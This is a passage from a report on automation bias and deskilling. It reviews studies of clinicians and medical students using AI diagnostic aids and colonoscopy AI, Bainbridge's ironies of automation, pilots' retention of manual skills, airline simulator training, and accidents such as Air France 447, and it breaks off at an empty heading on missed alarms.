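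Physicians who consulted the model after making their own diagnoses unexpectedly influenced its answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 3 percent of cases when it worked independently and in 48 percent when it had received the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. A physician who enters her suspected diagnosis and gets agreement may take it for independent confirmation when the model has partly repeated her own view.

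In the second-opinion group, the model's advice raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, or about 8 percent. Eleven of those 12 scores fell by one point out of four, and the other fell by two. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

Everett's trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh's, and physicians without AI scored about the same in both, but only Everett's found a clear benefit from AI. Everett's team credits its custom system, which made the model respond to the physician's reasoning. Experience with generative AI may also have helped, since 32 percent of participants in Goh's trial were using it for the first time, compared with 8 percent in Everett's.

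### Students who have not yet learned to diagnose

Medical students have less knowledge than physicians to help them recognise a wrong answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year students who had not started clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again.

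Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI's influence on them higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. A supervisor who asks a student whether the AI influenced them would therefore learn little about whether the student's answer is sound.

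The weakest students gained the most, though this may be partly a statistical effect. Students who score badly on one attempt often do better on the next without any help, because some of the low score was bad luck. Hayden's exercise had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gain came from this effect. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a study of software that drafts clinical notes, includes the same caution about gains among its weaker students.

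In the randomised trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students solved three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those with only traditional resources. They also did better than ChatGPT alone, unlike Everett's physicians and those in the Lahore companion trial. The rheumatology trial shows how much a good model can help a beginner with the case at hand, but it did not test whether the students could recognise bad advice or solve a similar case later without help.

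### Do the gains outweigh the errors?

Three of these studies planted no errors in the model's advice and recorded people's answers before and after they saw it, so they show both when the advice corrected a wrong answer and when it led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Study | What was counted | Better | Worse | Better for each one worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Physicians' answers | 110 | 23 | 4.8 |
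| Everett and colleagues | Cases, model as second opinion | 52 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Hayden and colleagues | Students | 65 | 26 | 2.5 |

The gains clearly outnumber the losses in all three. According to *AI Consilium*, reviews and meta-analyses from 2026 also find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures, although the effects vary widely and publication bias may inflate them. Qazi's result does not contradict this. Because half of the cases contained errors, it shows how much harm a wrong answer can do, but not how often wrong answers occur.

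The CORA figures give a rough estimate of how accurate such a system must be to help. Physicians gained about 16 points when it was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong, so if they responded the same way at other accuracy levels, it would break even at about 53 percent accuracy. CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, and physicians would have scored higher by always adopting its answer than they did by using their own judgment. However, these were exam questions with a single best answer.

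All of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. Everett's trial used a version of GPT-4, and the Qazi and rheumatology trials used GPT-4o. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. When they tested models without the search system on recent dermatology case reports, Llama 4 answered 51 percent of questions correctly and GPT-5 77 percent. Newer models have surpassed GPT-5 too, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first in *AI Consilium*'s comparison of eight models. A later trial of accuracy cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1.

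Better models should reduce the number of errors physicians have to catch. If CORA had been right 97 percent of the time and physicians had deferred to its errors at the same rate, they would have given up about four correct answers instead of 17. But they might defer to a larger share of the errors, because people tend to check a more reliable tool less, and the errors that remain may be the hardest for physicians to recognise.

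## Does relying on automation wear away the skill to work without it?

To reject wrong advice, a physician has to recognise that it is wrong, which usually means judging the case as she would without the software. In Kücking's wound study, for example, people with certified training in wound care followed fewer of the wrong recommendations. If using software gradually weakens a physician's ability to judge cases without it, automation bias will reinforce itself, because she will be less sure of her own judgment, follow the software more and so practise less. Most of the experiments described so far tested people over a session or two, so they could not detect such a decline.

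*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Losing a skill does not always matter. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter points out that new technology has made many skills obsolete without doing harm. Few physicians could now examine a heart the way their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, answers that AI is different because it needs human supervision throughout its use. Developers train an algorithm on data from one period, and its performance can worsen as patients and equipment change, so someone has to be able to notice when it does.

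### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and people stood by in case something went wrong. Designers automated the work because they considered the operators unreliable, but left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

Skills fade without use, so experienced plant operators who have spent years monitoring a computer may no longer be good at controlling the plant by hand. They take over only when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have the time.

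Knowledge fades in a similar way. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. She expected operators taught this in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it. Computer advice did not solve the problem either, because an operator who follows it "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

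Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by few experiments. A physician is also in a better position than the plant operator it describes, because someone who reads an ECG program's diagnosis has usually talked to the patient and can look at the tracing. The argument therefore applies more strongly where software takes over the judgment than where a physician forms her own view first.

She suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, by training on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She also saw that operators of the most successful automation might need the most training, because they would rarely have to intervene.

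### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Many airlines let pilots switch the automation off occasionally to stay in practice, but only two of the 16 said they ever flew with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.

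Even so, the pilots' hand-flying remained good. While descending towards the airport without either aid, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 opportunities and strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant.

When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed more often with partial automation than with none. They did so in 12 of 32 opportunities when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, and in 2 of 32 when they steered by hand with both off. Casner and colleagues had seen a hint of a similar problem during the descent, and suspected that the cause was the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of how it behaves when the autopilot is off.

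The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks that computers usually handle for them than with hand-flying. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that the flight computer had replaced. All but one could still tune the equipment, but the pilots missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 opportunities, by an average of 4,686 feet. Their altitude errors when hand-flying the descent had averaged under 1,000 feet.

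Pilots also had difficulty recognising instrument failures. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of these failures, then introduced one error into the pilot's own heading indicator and another into the pilot's altimeter. The pilot could have caught both errors by checking other instruments in the cockpit. Finally, the researchers blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading was wrong. Some pilots may have missed these failures because they were waiting for a warning, which would be complacency rather than a lost skill.

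Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that found a similar split between manual and mental skills in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build a mental picture of where the aircraft is and keep updating it.

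Pilots can keep doing that mental work with the automation on, since crews are supposed to check the computer's calculations as it goes along. About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew without aids. How often their thoughts wandered with the automation on was also related to their performance on the navigation and failure tasks. Pilots who stay mentally involved may keep their skills, but weaker navigators may also be the ones who lose interest.

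In a simulator study by Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues, *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, professional airline pilots flew more accurately and had a lower workload with more automation, but spent less time looking at important primary flight parameters. This suggests one way that pilots lose practice at scanning their instruments. However, the effect is immediate, and the pilots might have scanned perfectly well as soon as the automation was off.

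Hand-flying skills can also decay. Behrend and Lafargue (2019) cite research that found long-haul pilots the most vulnerable. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off, though that is a single anecdote. Casner's experiment tested each pilot only once, so we can only infer how much skill they had lost.

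If the same division holds in medicine, physicians would keep their examination technique longer than their ability to follow a patient's changing condition and notice when something does not fit. Nobody seems to have tested this. The direct evidence on skill loss in clinicians comes from colonoscopy, where researchers can easily count what the physician finds.

### The Polish study

During a colonoscopy, a physician looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one. AI systems that draw a box around suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

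*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once introduced, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience.

Their detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but something other than the AI may have caused much of it.

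Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, shortly after the centres in the study introduced AI. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have given each one less attention. The median age of patients examined without AI also fell from 62 to 59, and older patients have far more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by separating patients under 60 from the rest.

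The results on days with AI are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. The detection rate on those days was 25.3 percent, lower than before the endoscopists had any AI. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later examinations differed in some other way, for example because the patients had fewer adenomas.

The loss was also concentrated among the five women endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 points instead of 6. An unusually high rate over a few months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the two centres with the highest starting rates. The average endoscopist contributed only about 40 examinations to each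 period. Rajiv Bhuta, a physician who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that his own rate could vary by 8 percent or more by chance in a sample that small.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. After decades of practice, they would be unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they could easily come to rely on the AI's boxes and search less thoroughly without them. A reminder might be enough to fix that habit, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Marcin Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The researchers had no data on how long each endoscopist spent looking, and they did not test whether the drop was reversible.

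### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the trial, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

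| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal" as well.

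The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. The odds of finding a growth fell by 31 percent among the Polish endoscopists and by 7 percent among the experienced Norwegians. A rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so it could be due to chance. The Norwegian confidence interval also includes a drop in the detection rate from 28 to about 23 percent.

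Differences in study design could explain the rest. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so any habit of waiting for the AI's box would have been fresh. In Norway, the AI was no longer in use, and the experienced group's final examinations came on average about four months after their examinations with AI, which left time for old habits to return.

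The two studies also counted different things, so an endoscopist who started missing only tiny adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The Polish data offer some support for this possibility, since the number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

Greater exposure to AI does not explain the difference. The experienced Norwegians each performed about 180 examinations with AI, while the Polish endoscopists each performed about 40, plus their share of the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers left out. If skill declined steadily with use, the Norwegians should have lost more. But the AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it.

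Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes unaided work worse, trials in which the same physicians alternate between working with and without it will overstate its benefit. In the months after the AI arrived in Poland, detection was 25.3 percent with it and 22.4 percent without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. Measured against the earlier rate of 28.4 percent, there was no gain. The Norwegian results suggest that this distortion is small or absent in some settings. The Polish team wants randomised crossover trials to settle the question.

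### Skills that trainees never acquire

The Polish endoscopists had all learned to find adenomas long before they saw an AI system. Bainbridge noticed a similar pattern in the automated plants of the early 1980s, where the supervisors were former manual operators with skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, could therefore stay hidden for years, until the people who trained without automation retire.

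The seven inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists provide the closest clinical evidence. They found more polyps while the AI was on, but not when they later worked without it. Once the analysis accounted for differences between endoscopists, their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as at the start. The unadjusted rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but three of the weaker performers did only 56 examinations between them then, which raised the average.

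The AI may also have held them back. Their average examination in the last phase came about 17 months after their average examination in the first, and people at that stage might be expected to improve in that time. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether they would have improved without it. They had also all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the result is little evidence of how AI would affect a beginner who has it from the first day.

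An experiment with programmers comes closer to testing beginners. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 people learning to use an unfamiliar software library. According to the article, those who simply let an AI write the code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without one. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better, though they may have been keener learners to begin with. Learning a software library takes far less time than learning to diagnose, so the effect may be a different size in medicine.

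Some hospitals are acting before better evidence is available. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. A proper test would randomly assign new trainees to learn with AI from the start or only after reaching a set standard without it, and later compare how well both groups worked without AI. Trainees who had to wait for the AI might learn more, but their patients could be harmed by the delay. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about eight more patients per hundred when the AI was on.

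## How do airlines train pilots to work with automation?

Airline pilots stay in practice by flying by hand and by training on a simulator, both of which Bainbridge suggested. The simulator is better for practising with faulty automation, because an instructor can make the automation fail at an awkward moment without endangering anyone.

### What a full-flight simulator reproduces

A full-flight simulator is a replica of one aircraft type's cockpit on a moving platform, with a computer-generated view outside the windows. The instruments, warnings and autopilot respond to the pilots as they would in the air, and the instructor can use a control panel to make them fail.

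Regulators grade simulators by how closely they match the aircraft. A consultation document from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, compares training devices on 14 features, including motion, visuals, weather and terrain. A level D simulator, the most advanced kind, has to match the specific aircraft on all 14. Level C has a lower standard for four of them, including visuals and terrain, and the simpler devices do not have to move. Hand-flying exercises require controls that become heavier or lighter as flight conditions change, except in the most basic devices.

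### A session in the simulator

Evidence-based training is a form of recurrent training that airlines build around competencies, using accident and flight data to choose the content. Under the European version, each pilot completes two modules a year, each with two simulator sessions, according to EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024). A module starts with an evaluation, in which the crew fly a realistic scenario while the instructor looks for weaknesses. The crew spend the rest of the module training on set manoeuvres and further scenarios.

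The evaluation flight described here is invented, but its main failure is one of the example scenarios in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2021), the agency's guidance on complying with its training rules.

The instructor briefs a captain and a first officer on the aims of the session and how the grading works, but not on what will go wrong. The pilots then plan the flight from the kind of paperwork they would receive at work, with a route, a weather forecast and a fuel figure.

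In the simulator, the captain is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The first officer is the pilot monitoring, who watches that path, talks to air traffic control and checks the captain's actions. Little happens for the first half hour. Near the destination, the instructor, playing the controller, clears them to descend to 3,000 feet. The captain sets that altitude, the autopilot starts the descent, and both pilots confirm the setting.

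EASA suggests timing the failure for a moment of high workload, such as when the crew are preparing for final approach. While the first officer is extending the flaps, the autopilot fails to level off at 3,000 feet. No alarm sounds, and the aircraft continues descending smoothly.

If the first officer is watching the altimeter, he calls out the deviation. The captain disconnects the autopilot, levels off by hand and climbs back. They must then decide whether to continue the approach or break it off and work out what happened. If both pilots are busy with the flaps and the checklist, they may notice the deviation only when a terrain warning sounds. Missing it until then would be an omission error like those Skitka's students made.

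EASA lists teamwork, problem-solving, situation awareness and workload management as the critical competencies for this scenario. It does not include either of its two competencies for controlling the flight path, one for manual flying and one for automation. Levelling off is easy for airline pilots, so the difficulty is noticing that they need to do it.

In the debrief, the instructor asks the pilots to assess themselves before giving his own view. He uses the notes he took throughout the session to look for the cause of each mistake. A captain who missed the altitude because he was trying to do three things at once needs help managing his workload, while one who misread the autopilot's display needs to learn how it works. Repeating the descent might not help either of them. The EASA manual criticises earlier training for having pilots repeat a manoeuvre "with no real understanding as to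 why it was not successfully flown".

The instructor then grades each pilot on nine competencies, usually on a scale of 1 to 5. A pilot who scores below the minimum in any competency receives more training and cannot return to normal flights until reaching an acceptable level.

These grades depend on the instructor's judgment, so airlines also have to check that instructors agree with one another. One way is to have them all grade the same recorded performance. The manual has nicknames for instructors whose grades consistently differ from the others', such as "the butcher" for one who is too strict and "Santa Claus" for one who is too lenient.

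### What each kind of training is for

**Crew resource management** teaches pilots to communicate, lead and divide work. It matters for automation because the second pilot is often the only independent check on what the first pilot and the autopilot are doing. That check fails if the second pilot notices a problem but says nothing. Many of the training scenarios involve no fault in the automation. In one, the cabin crew report the sound of water below the galley, which may mean a leaking toilet pipe that will soon damage the electronics.

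**Line-oriented flight training** has the crew fly a whole flight in real time, as in the invented session. They have to recognise a problem during ordinary work and deal with the consequences of their decisions until they land. In set manoeuvres, such as an engine failure on take-off, the pilot instead knows what to expect and practises responding smoothly and accurately.

Evidence-based training determines which situations crews face in training and how often. EASA used a large analysis of operational data to decide whether crews should cover each topic in every module, every year or at least once every three years. Automation management, manual control and monitoring belong in every module. Crews can't rehearse every possible fault, so airlines can group major failures by what the crew must do, such as act at once or cope without some instruments. Training on one failure then counts as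 practice for others in its group.

**Upset prevention and recovery training** prepares pilots for an aircraft that is pitching, rolling or slowing dangerously. European airlines using evidence-based training must cover some of the prevention material every year and all of it within three years. The recovery exercises also recur within three years and include stalls near the aircraft's maximum altitude. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

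**Hand-flying practice** maintains the skills pilots need when the automation stops or they switch it off. The upset training includes exercises without the autopilot or automatic throttle and, where possible, without the flight director. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye doctors and Lufthansa safety specialists, reports that pilots are also encouraged to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low.

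**Active monitoring** is harder to practise because a good colleague and a reliable autopilot make few errors for the monitoring pilot to catch. Instructors therefore introduce errors through a method called in-seat instruction. The instructor takes one pilot's seat and makes a plausible mistake, or quietly tells one of the pilots to make one. For example, the pilot flying selects the wrong autopilot mode or enters the wrong altitude. The other pilot has to notice, speak up and, if that does not work, take control.

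Pilots rehearse the takeover because of a pattern in accident data. According to EASA, when crews lose control of an aircraft, the pilot flying is often too overwhelmed to think clearly, while the pilot monitoring has a better grasp of the situation.

Pilots also follow a monitoring routine on ordinary flights. Ong and colleagues describe them recording their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and comparing the figures with the flight plan. This makes pilots check the figures even when nothing seems wrong. The feedback loops described by Reichenbach and colleagues would otherwise discourage such checks.

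### Stepping down the automation

Pilots also learn what to do when they no longer understand what the automation is doing. According to Ong and colleagues, the crew should reduce the level of automation step by step, or disengage it entirely, and keep manual control until they understand the situation again.

Pilots can move between several levels of automation in an airliner. At the highest, a flight computer guides the autopilot along a programmed route. At the next level down, the pilot selects a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot follows them. Below that, the pilot flies by hand with the flight director's guidance, and at the lowest level, the pilot flies by hand using only the basic instruments.

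Suppose the aircraft turns left when both pilots expected it to go straight on. Under the rule, the pilot flying manually selects the right heading and, if the aircraft still does not respond as expected, disconnects the autopilot. The crew can search the flight computer for the mistake once the aircraft is going where they want. If they searched first, it would continue in the wrong direction while they looked.

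The rule gives pilots an agreed response that does not require a diagnosis. It also makes it less awkward to override a machine that may turn out to be right, because the crew only have to admit that they are confused. However, it cannot help a crew who wrongly believe that they understand the automation, as people who have accepted a false output usually do.

Intermediate levels of automation can also cause problems. Casner's pilots, for example, held their speed less well with partial automation than with none. A crew that turns off only some of the automation needs to know exactly which tasks it has taken back.

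Ong and colleagues point out that automatic landing systems have published limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and that pilots may not use the systems outside those limits. With systems like these, pilots don't have to wait until they are confused to stop using them.

### Three accidents that shaped the training

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings began to disagree, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the pilot flying then raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4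 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, and all 228 people on board died (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*).

The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. But the copilots had never practiced hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Neither called for that procedure, although they had noticed that the speed readings were lost.

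Some of the other aids may then have misled the crew. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA argues that their return made them more believable, since a pilot would assume that bars on the screen were valid, and that they may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up. The procedure the crew did not apply is in effect a full step down in automation. It includes switching off the flight director, which would have removed this possible source of wrong guidance.

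The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss such warnings as false, which is under-reliance. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the data became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The recordings cannot show what he was thinking, but a pilot who took the silence to mean the aircraft was safe would have been wrong.

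The BEA recommended that EASA require regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. It also criticised the design of the warnings and doubted a basic assumption behind emergency procedures, that a crew can first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault quickly enough to choose the right checklist.

Colgan Air Flight 3407 had crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February of the same year. The autopilot was on as the aircraft slowed during its approach, and the crew did not notice how low the speed had become. The stick shaker, a device that rattles the control columns to warn of an approaching stall, then activated, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled back when he should have lowered the nose. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the captain's response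 to the stick shaker as the cause and the crew's failure to monitor their speed as a contributing factor.

The crew of the Colgan flight had stopped checking something that the automation was not controlling. The automation did not give them false information. In 2013, after Congress demanded better training, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring American airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and upsets. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

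The pilots of Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, thought the automatic throttle would maintain their speed. The pilot flying had selected an autopilot mode that began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled speed. The NTSB cited this unintended deactivation, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing among the causes. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not adequately explained the system's complexities. The NTSB reports that three passengers died, while Ong and colleagues report four.

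The Asiana crash involved a **misunderstood mode**, in which the automation works as designed but the pilots are wrong about what it is doing. This differs from a wrong aid because the mode display was correct. The pilots could have discovered their mistake by reading the display, but only if they knew what the mode meant.

### What the rules require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for national regulators, calls for two proficiency checks a year, and two similar checks less than four months apart do not meet this standard. The FAA's long-standing rules for airlines require captains to pass a check every 12 months and to complete either another check or a simulator course every six months, although airlines can get approval for a different schedule.

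In Europe, EASA's *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025) gives a "notional" figure of 48 simulator hours every three years. An airline may provide fewer, down to a minimum of 36, if it achieves an equivalent level of safety. Writers often cite the 48 hours, and Ong and colleagues say that the European Union "mandates" them, although the guidance they cite allows fewer. The figure is consistent with two modules a year, since 12 sessions in three years would last four hours each.

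The 48-hour figure also applies only to airlines with a full, or "baseline", programme of evidence-based training. These programmes are voluntary, according to a commenter in an EASA consultation. An airline must first run a mixed programme for at least three years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2193* (European Commission, 2020) defines a mixed programme as one that devotes part of recurrent training to the new method but keeps the ordinary licence checks. The figure may therefore not apply to many pilots at European airlines.

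Under a 2026 European Commission regulation, airlines and training schools can match each task to a training device with the right technical capabilities. Previously, they had to choose a device by its overall type and level. The change covers recurrent training and courses for pilots learning to fly a new type of aircraft.

AFM's *EASA's 2028 FSTD rules create new course design options for ATOs* explains that these courses have normally included at least 32 hours in training devices, with 16 of them in a full-flight simulator. A course designed under the new method can include fewer than 16 hours in a device of that standard if the school shows that it has suitable equipment for every task. This could make some automation training cheaper, since a pilot doesn't need a moving cockpit to practise reading a mode display.

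### How much of the training concerns automation bias?

The 48 hours also have to cover engine failures, bad weather, medical emergencies and much else. The table sorts some of the automation and instrument failures in EASA's guidance for modern jets.

| Kind of failure | Example in the guidance | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent aid, obvious | The autopilot disconnects in cruise, or an automatic landing fails below 1,000 feet | Take over |
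| Absent aid, silent | The autopilot does not level off at the selected altitude | Notice, then take over |
| Wrong aid | The airspeed readings are unreliable, or a GPS failure makes the aircraft's calculated position drift | Reject the false information and use other evidence |
| Misunderstood mode | A controller changes the cleared altitude just as the autopilot is levelling off | Read the mode display and correct the setting |

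The two middle rows are the most relevant to automation bias. A silent failure tests for omission errors, and a wrong aid tests for commission errors. An obvious failure mainly tests whether the pilot can fly without the automation. Misunderstood modes are partly a problem of complacency, because a crew can fail to check the display, but better knowledge of the system would prevent many of these errors.

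EASA gives 17 example scenarios for automation management. The automation itself stops or fails in only two of them, one where the autopilot disconnects and one where it does not level off. In the other 15, it generally works, and the crew must manage it through events such as an engine failure, a late change of route or an emergency descent. None of the 17 clearly requires the crew to reject false advice. An airline could therefore cover automation management in every module for three years without showing its pilots automation that was wrong.

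That count leaves out relevant practice under other headings. Unreliable airspeed appears under manual control, the drifting position under crew resource management, and the planted mode errors under monitoring. Airlines can also write their own scenarios. Still, when the syllabus includes false information, much of the exercise may concern what to do after the crew have recognised it. A pilot who practises flying with unreliable airspeed learns which nose angle and thrust setting will keep the aircraft safe, but he may get little practice in doubting a plausible reading if the instructor has announced the exercise or the readings are obviously wrong.

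Airlines therefore have a well-developed method for rehearsing failures, but they use only a small part of it to address automation bias, the problem that Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists faced. This is reasonable in aviation, where many dangerous situations call for flying skill and good teamwork. A hospital that copied the syllabus unchanged would get a course mainly about managing emergencies.

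Pilots also expect something to go wrong in a simulator, even though EASA wants some events to come as a surprise, so they will probably check more carefully than they would late on a routine flight. The BEA noticed a similar problem with inspections on real flights, where crews know what the inspector wants to see and generally do it. A good grade is therefore better evidence that pilots can catch a failure than that they will be looking for one at work.

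## Does practising with failures reduce over-reliance?

Simulator training can only help clinicians if practice reduces over-reliance. A leading 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin had already run two experiments in which people who practised with a failing aid checked it more than people who had only been warned. In the later life-support experiment, students who had seen one early failure made far fewer commission errors than the others.

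Much of the conflict comes from the word "prevented". Practice reduced errors in these experiments but did not eliminate them, as some people still missed faults or followed false advice afterwards. Manzey himself seems to see no contradiction. In a 2012 article, he and his colleagues suggest that operator training should take account of the value of experiencing failures, citing the 2010 review in support.

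The review also says that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency. This is consistent with the experiments, because a person can use a reliable machine for years and get almost no practice at catching its mistakes.

### False diagnoses in training

The aid in the Berlin life-support simulation sounded an alarm when something broke and named the cause. The alarm can fail to sound during a fault, and the diagnosis can be wrong.

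Bahner and colleagues describe the laboratory's first training experiment, which had 24 participants. Some received false diagnoses while learning to use the aid, and a control group only heard that failures might occur. In the test that followed, the participants who had experienced false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, while the aid was silent, they looked at the system no more often than the control group, and they still assumed that no alarm meant no fault.

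Five participants (about 21 percent) followed a false diagnosis during the test. That is too few to show whether practice reduced these commission errors, so this experiment is evidence only that practice increases checking. The evidence that practice also reduces commission errors comes mainly from the larger life-support experiment, where the difference was only just significant.

In the life-support experiment, students who had seen an early failure opened more of the necessary data than the others, but Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two groups spent on verification. That is encouraging, because more checking might be expected to take more time. However, each group in this comparison had only 22 students, and each reading was one click away, whereas a physician who wants to check a risk score may have to re-examine the patient.

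### Missed alarms in training

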